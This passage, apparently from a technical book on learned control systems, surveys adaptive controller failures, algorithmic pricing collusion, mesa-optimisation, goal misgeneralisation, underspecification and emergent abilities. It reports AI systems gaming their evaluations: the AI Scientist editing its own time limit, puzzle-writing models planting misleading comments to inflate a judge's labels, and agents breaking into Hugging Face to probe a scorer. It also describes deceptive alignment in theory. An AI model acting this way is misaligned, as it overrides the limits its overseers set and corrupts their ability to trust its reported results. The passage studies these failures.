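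Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft's last flight on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence of events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the electric motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the data reaching the ground became erratic. The aircraft slowly turned sideways to its path while the ground controller kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. By 10:34:30 the aircraft had come out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

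The adaptive controller was therefore one cause among several, and most of the others came first. Managers had not required anyone to test the experiment's motor at high altitude. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground staff had called off the mission. Adams seems to have mistaken which of two display modes an important instrument was in. He also appears to have forgotten to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control, and switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. But the same analysis attributes the aircraft's destruction to the loads that the oscillation put on its structure. The controller did not cause the experiment's electrical fault, but after Adams recovered from the spin, it left him no way to save the aircraft.

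An earlier reconstruction, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, gives the controller a larger role. They simulated the flight with a model of the MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted sideways, spun and dived, but with a modern adaptive controller it completed the same flight safely. However, they worked from the radio transcript, without recorded flight data, and chose the fault themselves. In the real flight, the arcing had stopped a few seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulation shows that a better controller could handle one severe fault, but not that modern methods would have brought every X-15 flight home safely, as the paper claims.

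Engineers knew that the MH-96, which did not follow the rule k′ = y², tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, and they considered this harmless. In an article on the lessons of the crash, NASA (2015) reports that describing-function analysis, an old pencil-and-paper technique, explains the oscillation. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, warned that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss as the only aerospace accident up to then to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

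NASA borrowed the idea of adjusting the gain for its Space Launch System rocket, but kept a fixed-gain controller as the base. The adaptive part increases the response when the rocket strays too far from its course and reduces it when unwanted frequencies appear. In 2013, engineers tested it on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's.

### Changing the data one learns from

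In the examples so far, the controller's actions determined which data it collected, but they can also change the situation that produces the data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a crash-prediction program's warnings may make people drive more carefully, which changes the crash data. Snow also causes a distribution shift for a program trained in summer, but that shift is not auto-induced because the program did not cause the snow.

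A controller's actions normally change the data it receives later, and this is often desirable. A thermostat, for example, is meant to change the temperatures it will measure. These changes cause trouble when designers assume that the system will not exploit them. A news service might want a program to predict what its readers will click on. The program could raise its accuracy score either by getting better at prediction or by making the readers easier to predict.

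Designers sometimes try to rule out the second method by making the program short-sighted, so that training credits each action only with its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this approach in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where a program plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
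| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives an immediate reward 0.5 higher than cooperating, so a short-sighted program should defect every time and receive −0.5 a turn. Constant cooperation would yield 0 a turn, which is better in the long run only because each move improves the conditions for the next. Cooperation is therefore a sign that the program has begun to exploit the shift it causes in those conditions.

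With an ordinary policy-gradient method, the programs almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique in which many copies learn side by side and the worst fifth are regularly replaced with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards, which were unchanged, but in large populations the copies often cooperated. As the table shows, when the copies are compared, any that cooperated on its previous move scores at least 0, while any that defected scores −0.5 or less. The selection step therefore favours copies that have cooperated, even though the learning inside each copy does not favour cooperation.

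Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, failed the test even without a population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The program usually repeats its last move, so when it cooperates, it has usually cooperated on the previous turn too, and a turn that follows cooperation brings a higher reward. Its estimates therefore credit the current action with a benefit that the previous one produced.

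The second experiment simulated a news service. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. When predictors of equal accuracy were compared, the extra shift appeared only above 60 per cent accuracy, so tests on weaker predictors would not have revealed it.

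Krueger's team built these shifts into the simulation, so the results are not evidence about any real news service. They do show that changing the training method can alter which strategies a system finds, even when the reward stays the same. As a remedy, the team proposed rotating the programs among several copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefits another. This mostly worked in the prisoner's dilemma but failed in the news simulation.

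### Several learners on one plant

When two controllers learn on the same plant, each one's surroundings include the other. For the first controller, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* is

P₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ π₂(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the second controller's possible actions *b*, and π₂ is the second controller's policy. The physical plant, P, may never change. But each time the second controller learns something, π₂ changes, and the first faces a different plant. Its old data describe conditions that no longer exist. The usual proofs that a learning algorithm will settle on a good policy assume a fixed plant, so they do not apply. In hide-and-seek, this mutual pressure kept producing new strategies long after either team could have beaten its original opponent.

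Two controllers need little coordination to cause trouble through gain drift. If both act on the delayed plant from earlier, their gains add up, and so does their drift. The total reaches the limit of 15.7 at about t = 646, half the time that one controller takes, while each gain is only 7.9. Remedies that work for one controller may not work for two. A bound of 10 was safe for one controller, but two controllers that each stay within it can reach a total of 20. Testing each controller separately would not reveal this problem.

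### Pricing programs

The best-known experiments with several learners concern pricing, where the system being controlled is a market. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program chose from 15 prices based on what every firm had charged in the previous period, and learned only from its own profit. The programs could not exchange messages and were not instructed to cooperate. High prices were not guaranteed, since the independent learners that Dharna and colleagues describe betrayed each other continually in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

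The economists measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the firms act as a single monopolist. If competition would earn each firm 100 and monopoly 150, a profit of 140 gives a Δ of 0.8. With two firms, Δ was usually between 0.7 and 0.9. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

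High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, the team forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and over the next few periods both returned to roughly the earlier level. The firm that made the first cut usually lost more than it gained. Economists expect cartels to hold together through this pattern of punishment and forgiveness, and here it arose from separate programs that each pursued their own profit.

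Critics doubt that the result carries over to real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Half a million periods would take almost a year with one price change a minute, and nearly 1,400 years with one a day. Demand and costs were also much steadier than in most markets. Firms could train their programs in simulation first, but a program would then meet rivals with different training, and the punishments they had learned might not match. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the algorithm's inner workings in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and found no immediate reason for alarm.

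In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated independent learners that operated batteries, buying electricity when it was cheap and selling it when it was expensive. These learners also reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attribute this more to poor exploration than to sophistication, since programs that stop experimenting too early may never discover that competing would be profitable. This explanation is plausible because the Q-learning programs in Krueger's test cooperated through an estimation error, without any strategy of punishment.

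The distinction matters to a regulator because better exploration may cure a failure to learn but could leave in place a strategy that punishes price cuts. Calvano's forced price cuts support the punishment explanation in his market, but they do not show which explanation applies to bidders in a power market, where a program may see only the market price, not what each rival did.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, and the law requires stations to report price changes, so detailed records exist. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to rivals.

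In a working paper, the economists estimated that adoption raised profit margins by about 9 per cent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent when both did. Better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations without competitors and stations that adopted alone, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which is consistent with slow learning. But the economists could not inspect the software, so they cannot tell whether it learned to punish price cuts or whether fast automatic price matching made cuts pointless without any learning.

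### Collusion inside a training system

Engineers sometimes put several learners into one training system on purpose. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses three to produce a sequence of suitably difficult tasks. One program, the builder, designs mazes. Two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them, and only the protagonist is meant for later use. The builder's reward is

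regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The builder gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both solvers fail, or for an easy one, because both succeed. If the antagonist scores 0.9 on a maze and the protagonist scores 0.3, the builder's reward is the difference, 0.6. The builder should therefore keep producing mazes that can be solved but are still too hard for the protagonist.

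This arrangement rewards both the builder and the antagonist when the antagonist does well. The designers intended this to yield instructive mazes, but the formula also rewards a private code. The solvers see only the part of the maze near them, so a clue to where the exit lies would help. If the builder began placing a block to the left of the start whenever the exit lay to the left, and the antagonist learned to use that clue before the other solver did, regret would rise although the mazes had become no more instructive. Neither program would need a channel for messages or any instruction to cooperate, because each would repeat what had raised its own reward.

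The protagonist trains in the same mazes, so it could eventually learn the code too. Regret would then fall, and the builder would need another way to raise it. But after training, the protagonist might still look for the block beside the start in buildings where nobody had put one there to guide it.

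## Controllers that plan or acquire goals of their own

A maze solver that looks for a marker block where there is none is applying a rule that worked only in training. Most of the controllers described so far may be just large collections of such rules. Training compared many policies and kept what scored well, and the finished network only turns sensor readings into commands. But training might also produce a network that compares plans itself each time it runs, looking several moves ahead and choosing the plan with the best predicted result. Such a network could judge plans by a standard that differs from the reward used in training.

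### Search during training and search afterwards

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for numerical settings of the network that give a high return. The trained network may not be one, as an image classifier, for example, generally does no searching when it runs. The paper calls a trained network that does search a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits below the algorithm that trained it. A plainer term is learned optimiser.

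"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a bottle cap as an example of something that is not an optimiser. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. A PID controller is similar, because an engineer compares possible settings and the controller then only calculates its output from a formula. The learned cooling controllers did search among possible settings while they ran, but engineers had written the search and chosen its objective. In a learned optimiser, both come from training instead of from an engineer.

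### When training favours a learned optimiser

Noughts and crosses doesn't require search, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Search becomes more useful as a controller faces more varied situations. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration.

The training algorithm has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on tuning the response to each situation, which divides them N ways, or on building a search procedure that works in every situation. If a procedure that supplies *x* bits costs f(x) bits to build, each situation receives

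(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best choice of *x* is N/2, up to a maximum of 100, at which the procedure uses the whole budget.

| Different situations (N) | Bits per situation from tuning alone | Bits per situation with the best mix | Share of the mix from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 40% |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100% |

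Search adds almost nothing when there are ten situations, but with a thousand it supplies ten times as much as tuning could. The model exaggerates the advantage of search, because real situations overlap and a response tuned for one often helps in another. But it suggests that training favours a learned optimiser much less strongly for a cooling plant with a few operating modes than for a robot that has to work in strangers' houses.

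Other features of the network and its training also affect whether it learns to search. A network with memory can store intermediate results and continue a search from one step to the next. A training method that favours simple solutions may also favour search, since a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Limits on running time make search less likely to develop. Building in a search procedure by hand has the same effect, because the network then gains less from developing its own. Training also changes a network in small steps, so it may never produce a complete search procedure if a partial one is useless.

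### Why a good score does not reveal the objective

Training rewards a network only for its actions under the training conditions, so any internal objective that leads to the same actions there earns the same reward. For example, if the reward is for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red and nothing else is, a network that heads for doors will score the same as one that heads for red objects. Their scores will not differ until they are tested in a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door.

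The two objectives may also be linked by cause and effect. A cleaning robot might have the internal objective of getting as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. It would clean well while the floor was the easiest source of dust, but in a house with potted plants it might vacuum up the soil.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training might settle on a substitute for the correct objective because there are usually many substitutes and some are easier to compute. They compare this with evolution, which selects for reproduction but gave people a direct dislike of pain. Without that dislike, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later.

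"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) also describes a more extreme possibility, called deceptive alignment, in which a sufficiently capable network might score well in training only because doing so served a different objective of its own. The paper's arguments were theoretical, and it stated that the systems of the time certainly did not produce dangerous learned optimisers.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

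The best evidence that training can produce internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A type of network called DRC has a memory and carries out several rounds of internal computation per move. Its designers gave it no planning component and no explicit model of how the boxes move, but earlier researchers noticed that it solved more puzzles if they made it wait before its first move.

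Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network trained on 250 million moves. They guessed that a plan would consist of predictions about individual squares, namely whether the player would step onto a square again and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction.

To read these predictions, the researchers trained linear probes, which are classifiers that multiply the network's internal numbers by fixed weights and add up the results. Each probe used the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for a square, and had only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to have solved the puzzle by itself. Probes that received the picture of the board instead did far worse, so the network must have computed most of the information.

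When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once over successive rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some changed course after leading to a dead end. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds, its predictions of its own later moves became more accurate.

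The network might still have been choosing its moves in some other way, with the arrows as a by-product. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to its target. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then changed the network's internal numbers during play, adding the pattern that the probes associated with "never" on the short route and the pattern for the direction leading along the long route at its start. They counted a trial as a success only if the network took the long route and still solved the puzzle. For comparison, they repeated the test with patterns of similar size from probes with random weights.

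| Layer altered | Player took the long path: trained probes | Random probes | Box took the long route: trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random patterns varied widely between sets, so the smaller differences for boxes in the first two layers are less certain. But the overall result is hard to explain unless the plans affect the moves, because changing the plan sent the network along a different route and it could still finish the puzzle.

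The timing supports the same conclusion. The researchers examined the network after every million moves for the first 50 million of training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra waiting time only once they could decode its plans well with the probes.

The method suited this network well because the network's internal numbers form a grid that matches the board. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans as well as extending them comes mainly from examples. Bush and colleagues did not look for an internal objective, and nothing in their results suggests that the network had an objective other than solving the puzzle. The results support the claim that training can produce a planner, but they provide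 little evidence about whether a planner's objective will differ from the reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

In other experiments, trained agents have pursued something different from what earned them reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin was at the far right in all 100,000 different training levels. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

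Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent remains capable under new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its reward expressed. An agent that simply fell into the first pit it reached would be failing in a different, more familiar way.

The success rate alone can hide the problem by suggesting partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained in this way collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, since a coin often lies on the way to the end. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

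Langosco's team also investigated what the agent had learned to do. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. When the team made the wall permeable, the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The training method also used a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each position. The critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was present made no clear difference to its predictions. So the two networks had learned different substitutes for the reward, even though they were trained together on the same correct one.

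Other agents appeared to learn a colour or an object as the substitute goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect keys it did not need before opening the last chest.

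Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking call for different checks and remedies. The boat that circled in CoastRunners earned a high score because the score rewarded the wrong behaviour. In CoinRun the reward matched exactly what the researchers wanted, so rewriting it would not have helped, but the agent earned less of it once the coin moved. An engineer can therefore detect goal misgeneralisation by calculating the original reward under new conditions, whereas a reward hack looks like a success by that measure.

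More varied training helped. The agents ran past the coin much less often when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that placing the coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the test levels. But a little variety was not enough in one of Langosco's mazes, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. It kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese's positions in training covered quite a large area.

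### Does a goal-like controller have a goal?

The CoinRun agent may have learned little more than to move right and jump over hazards, since it had no memory and received one frame of the game at a time, although it looked as though it had a goal of its own when it ran past the coin to the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate a learned optimiser. They also propose a formal test of whether a policy is goal-directed, which compares how likely its path would be if it were pursuing a goal with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed rule. The test examines behaviour, so it cannot show whether the network represents a goal internally.

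A water tank shows how simple a controller can be and still fail in this way. Let *h* be the water level and *r* the level that the operators request. The controller sets the net flow into the tank to

u = a r + b − h

The water stops rising or falling when *u* is zero, at a level of a r + b. The correct settings are a = 1 and b = 0, which bring the water to whatever level the operators request. But if they always request 2 metres during training, the reward can only ensure that

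2a + b = 2

The settings *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 satisfy this equation, but they give the requested level no effect. If training starts with both constants at zero and follows the gradient, *a* changes twice as fast as *b*, because the formula multiplies *a* by the requested level of 2. Training then ends at *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4. When the operators later request 3 metres, they get 2.8.

This controller contains no search and no internal objective, yet it reliably brings the water to the wrong level. More varied training would have helped. Training with one other requested level would have determined both constants, since two points define a straight line. A neural network has far more constants and would generally need more variety.

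Many industrial policies are probably closer to this formula than to the Sokoban player. The fusion controller in Lausanne had a ten-thousandth of a second to produce each set of commands, which left little time for an internal search. Hubinger and colleagues expected most networks of their time to consist of "highly-tuned heuristics", because engineers used far more computation to train them than to run them. However, the lack of a memory does not rule out planning. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet, a common design that keeps no memory between moves.

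The distinction matters most to engineers when conditions change. An engineer who knows the constants can easily calculate the tank controller's error. A planner can respond to a blocked route by finding another, possibly one the engineers thought was closed. The Sokoban network kept forming plans when the researchers made walls appear and disappear during a level. This adaptability is useful if the planner's objective is right, but it makes the consequences of a wrong objective harder to predict.

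### When a language model writes or runs the controller

The available actions also limit what a controller can do. The Lausanne network could only send commands to 19 coils, so it could not rewrite the program that calculated its reward. A language model produces text, which may include code. Engineers can use it to write a control program or let it operate equipment through software as an agent. If it can also edit the simulator or the test, it can affect its own evaluation.

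Engineers might ask a language model to write a program that keeps the liquid in a simulated tank within 5 centimetres of the requested level. The model could pass the test by improving the program or by changing the test's tolerance to 50 centimetres. Engineers can read a written program more easily than a neural network's weights, but they need to check the test as carefully as the controller.

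A language model can affect the search even when it does not act. The NetHack program that ate a mould and hallucinated its target was an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, but a language model's judgments of what looked like progress had shaped its reward. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers suspected this guidance had made the agent explore more deeply and so find rare features of the game that earlier programs had missed. That explanation is plausible but speculative.

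Using a language model as the judge creates another weakness. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In an experiment that began with only three puzzles, the first model began simple programs with comments claiming they required advanced skills. The second model copied those claims into its labels, so the collection appeared much more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model. A language model's explanation of a controller would be equally poor evidence that the controller works as described.

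FunSearch, a system for mathematical problems, uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and an automatic checker to run each version and grade the result. Persuasive text cannot raise the grade, but the checker has to run code that nobody has inspected. Unless engineers isolate that code, a program in any system of this kind could raise its grade by interfering with the checker instead of solving the problem.

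The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses language models to design experiments, run them and write papers about the results. Its developers reported that when some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiments faster. The limit was set in code that the system could change. This is weak evidence of an acquired goal, because the developers were not training the language model on these experiments, and a human programmer might extend a time limit for ordinary reasons.

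In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive appeared to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

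## Why the solution is hard to forecast

Before training starts, engineers can often estimate how well a controller will score without knowing how it will achieve that score. Loon's engineers had good reason to expect a learned controller to keep balloons near a target, but they did not foresee that it would do so by drifting. After training, the policy is a fixed calculation, so engineers can feed it any set of readings and see which commands come out, but there are too many possible sets to test them all. The Lausanne network took about 90 measurements, and even with only ten possible values for each, there would be 10⁹⁰ combinations.

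### Predicting the result without the moves

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted them all. They did know that it would try to win and would probably succeed. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI theory, describes this combination of doubt about the actions and confidence about the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the concept after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An editor had told Vinge that nobody could write his proposed story about a superhumanly intelligent character.

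In the entry's example, a spectator gives each legal chess move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but only Deep Blue is likely to win. A move the spectator thought improbable is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, Deep Blue has probably found something the spectator missed. Engineers who see a strange command from a controller have to decide whether it is a mistake or a good move they missed. The first time a Loon balloon zig-zagged, the engineers wrongly took it for a mistake and overrode the controller.

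We can predict the outcome less confidently for a control system than for chess, because Deep Blue's programmers knew exactly what counted as winning. For a control system, we can safely predict only a high proxy reward, which the boat in CoastRunners earned without finishing the race. Even that prediction assumes that the controller is competent in the conditions it meets. On the EXL-50U tokamak, a policy that had worked in a surrogate model drifted on the real machine.

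Arbital's entry makes an exception for problems that are very simple and closed, where people may already know the best play. Control engineering has many such problems. Suppose a controller sets the rate *u* at which a quantity *x* changes, and training minimises the total over time of

x² + r u²

where *r* is the cost of using the actuator. Textbook theory gives the best policy exactly:

u = −x / √r

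If *r* is 0.25, the best gain is 2. Any training method that works will find a gain close to that, so an engineer can forecast the solution without training a controller. The two-actuator task was just as predictable, since a few lines of algebra give the 8 units from *b*. In both cases the score has a single best point that an engineer can calculate. Forecasting is much harder when the plant responds differently in different conditions, when the benefits of early actions come late, or when many quite different policies score almost equally well.

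### Policies that tie on the test

When many policies score equally well, the training data cannot determine which one training will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a training process underspecified. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, the number of cases grows at the rate

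β − 1/D

and the data reveal only this difference. For instance, β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.1 a day, so both fit the early data equally well. But by the standard formula for this model, the first pair implies that about 0.4 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 30 per cent. Which pair the fitting program returns depends on the values from which it starts. The water-tank controller had the same problem, because its training fixed only the sum 2a + b.

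D'Amour's team showed that large neural networks behave this way too. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws and therefore the network's starting values. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, altered copies, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds (percentage points) |
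|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The 50 networks performed almost equally well on ordinary images. On pixelated images, their scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which implies a gap of roughly 11 points between the best and worst networks if the scores follow a normal distribution. A network's score on ordinary images did not reliably indicate its score on the altered ones. Any two networks disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary images and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images.

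Distribution shift explains why the average score fell, but not why identically trained networks failed to different degrees. More data did not remove the variation. In the same test, 30 copies of a larger network that had first learned from about 300 million images were more accurate, but their scores on images with altered contrast still varied about 20 times as much as their scores on ordinary images.

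Similar differences appeared in medical software. Ten versions of a program that detects eye disease differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten versions of a program that classifies skin conditions also differed more on some skin types than overall, but the researchers could attribute most of that variation to small samples and called the result exploratory.

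All of these networks only made predictions. A controller's commands also affect its later readings, so two policies that differ slightly at first may reach quite different conditions. Retraining a controller with the same program, data and settings can therefore produce a policy that the earlier tests do not cover. Every new version is worth checking, with tests such as those Luo and colleagues ran on their cooling controller.

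Engineers can also use this variation. If they train ten policies with different seeds and all ten behave alike in some unusual condition, an eleventh probably will too. If the ten behave differently, the engineers know that their training does not determine how a policy will behave in that condition.

### Sudden changes with size

A team that has tested a small network would like to infer how a larger one will behave. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from language models, which companies have trained in many sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) surveys emergent abilities, which larger models show and smaller ones lack. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), when the score rose sharply. Scores for LaMDA,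 another family of language models, made the same jump at 68 billion.

Specialists have misjudged the limits of AI models. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. A later model, PaLM, did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the major design changes they had proposed.

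*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps in model performance came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*⁵.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
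|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with its size, the number of wrong digits falls steadily too, but fully correct answers stay rare for a long time and then become common. When the three researchers rescored GPT-3's answers by the number of wrong digits, the sudden improvement became gradual. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, were found using one of two all-or-nothing scores. When the researchers tested the smaller models on more arithmetic questions, even these did better than chance.

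A control policy that improves steadily can appear to improve suddenly if engineers count only completed runs. Suppose a test run lasts 400 steps and the policy has a fixed chance of losing control at each one. If that chance is 1 in 100, the policy completes about 2 per cent of its runs. At 1 in 1,000 it completes 67 per cent, and at 1 in 10,000 it completes 96 per cent. Tracking the failure rate per step would show the steady progress and improve the forecast, but the jump in completed runs still matters to the plant's operator.

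Wei's team had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because nobody could use it to predict the model size at which an ability would appear. Later work found jumps that remain even when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures their error in predicting text. On two sets of exam questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy and for two continuous scores, including one that Schaeffer's team had used to make jumps disappear.

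Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) draw on both sides of this debate in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. Once the networks were large enough for any to succeed, the proportion that did generally rose gradually with size. Researchers who train only one network at each size can easily mistake this gradual rise for a sudden change. If the chance of success is 20 per cent at one size and 80 per cent at the next, one run at each size will show failure followed by success 64 per cent of the time.

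*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten models at each size that differed in their random seed. Abilities such as completing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly during training, at times that varied with the seed. All the models at the two largest sizes learned to complete the sequence, but some of the smaller ones never did. Each jump in ability coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws on. Copying the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump gave that version most of the ability, so the jump was a real change in the model and not a product of the scoring.

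By 2026, the evidence supported Schaeffer's explanation for many of the reported jumps, especially in arithmetic, but not for all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that researchers can predict a language model's overall loss before training, but that sudden transitions prevent them from forecasting individual abilities in the same way. The studies that explain these transitions mostly used small models, and none involved a controller. The closest parallel in control is Pan and colleagues' finding that larger traffic policies parked cars where smaller ones had merged them.

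### How much testing is enough

Engineers can avoid extrapolating from smaller networks by testing the finished policy itself. If it fails in each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials show no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

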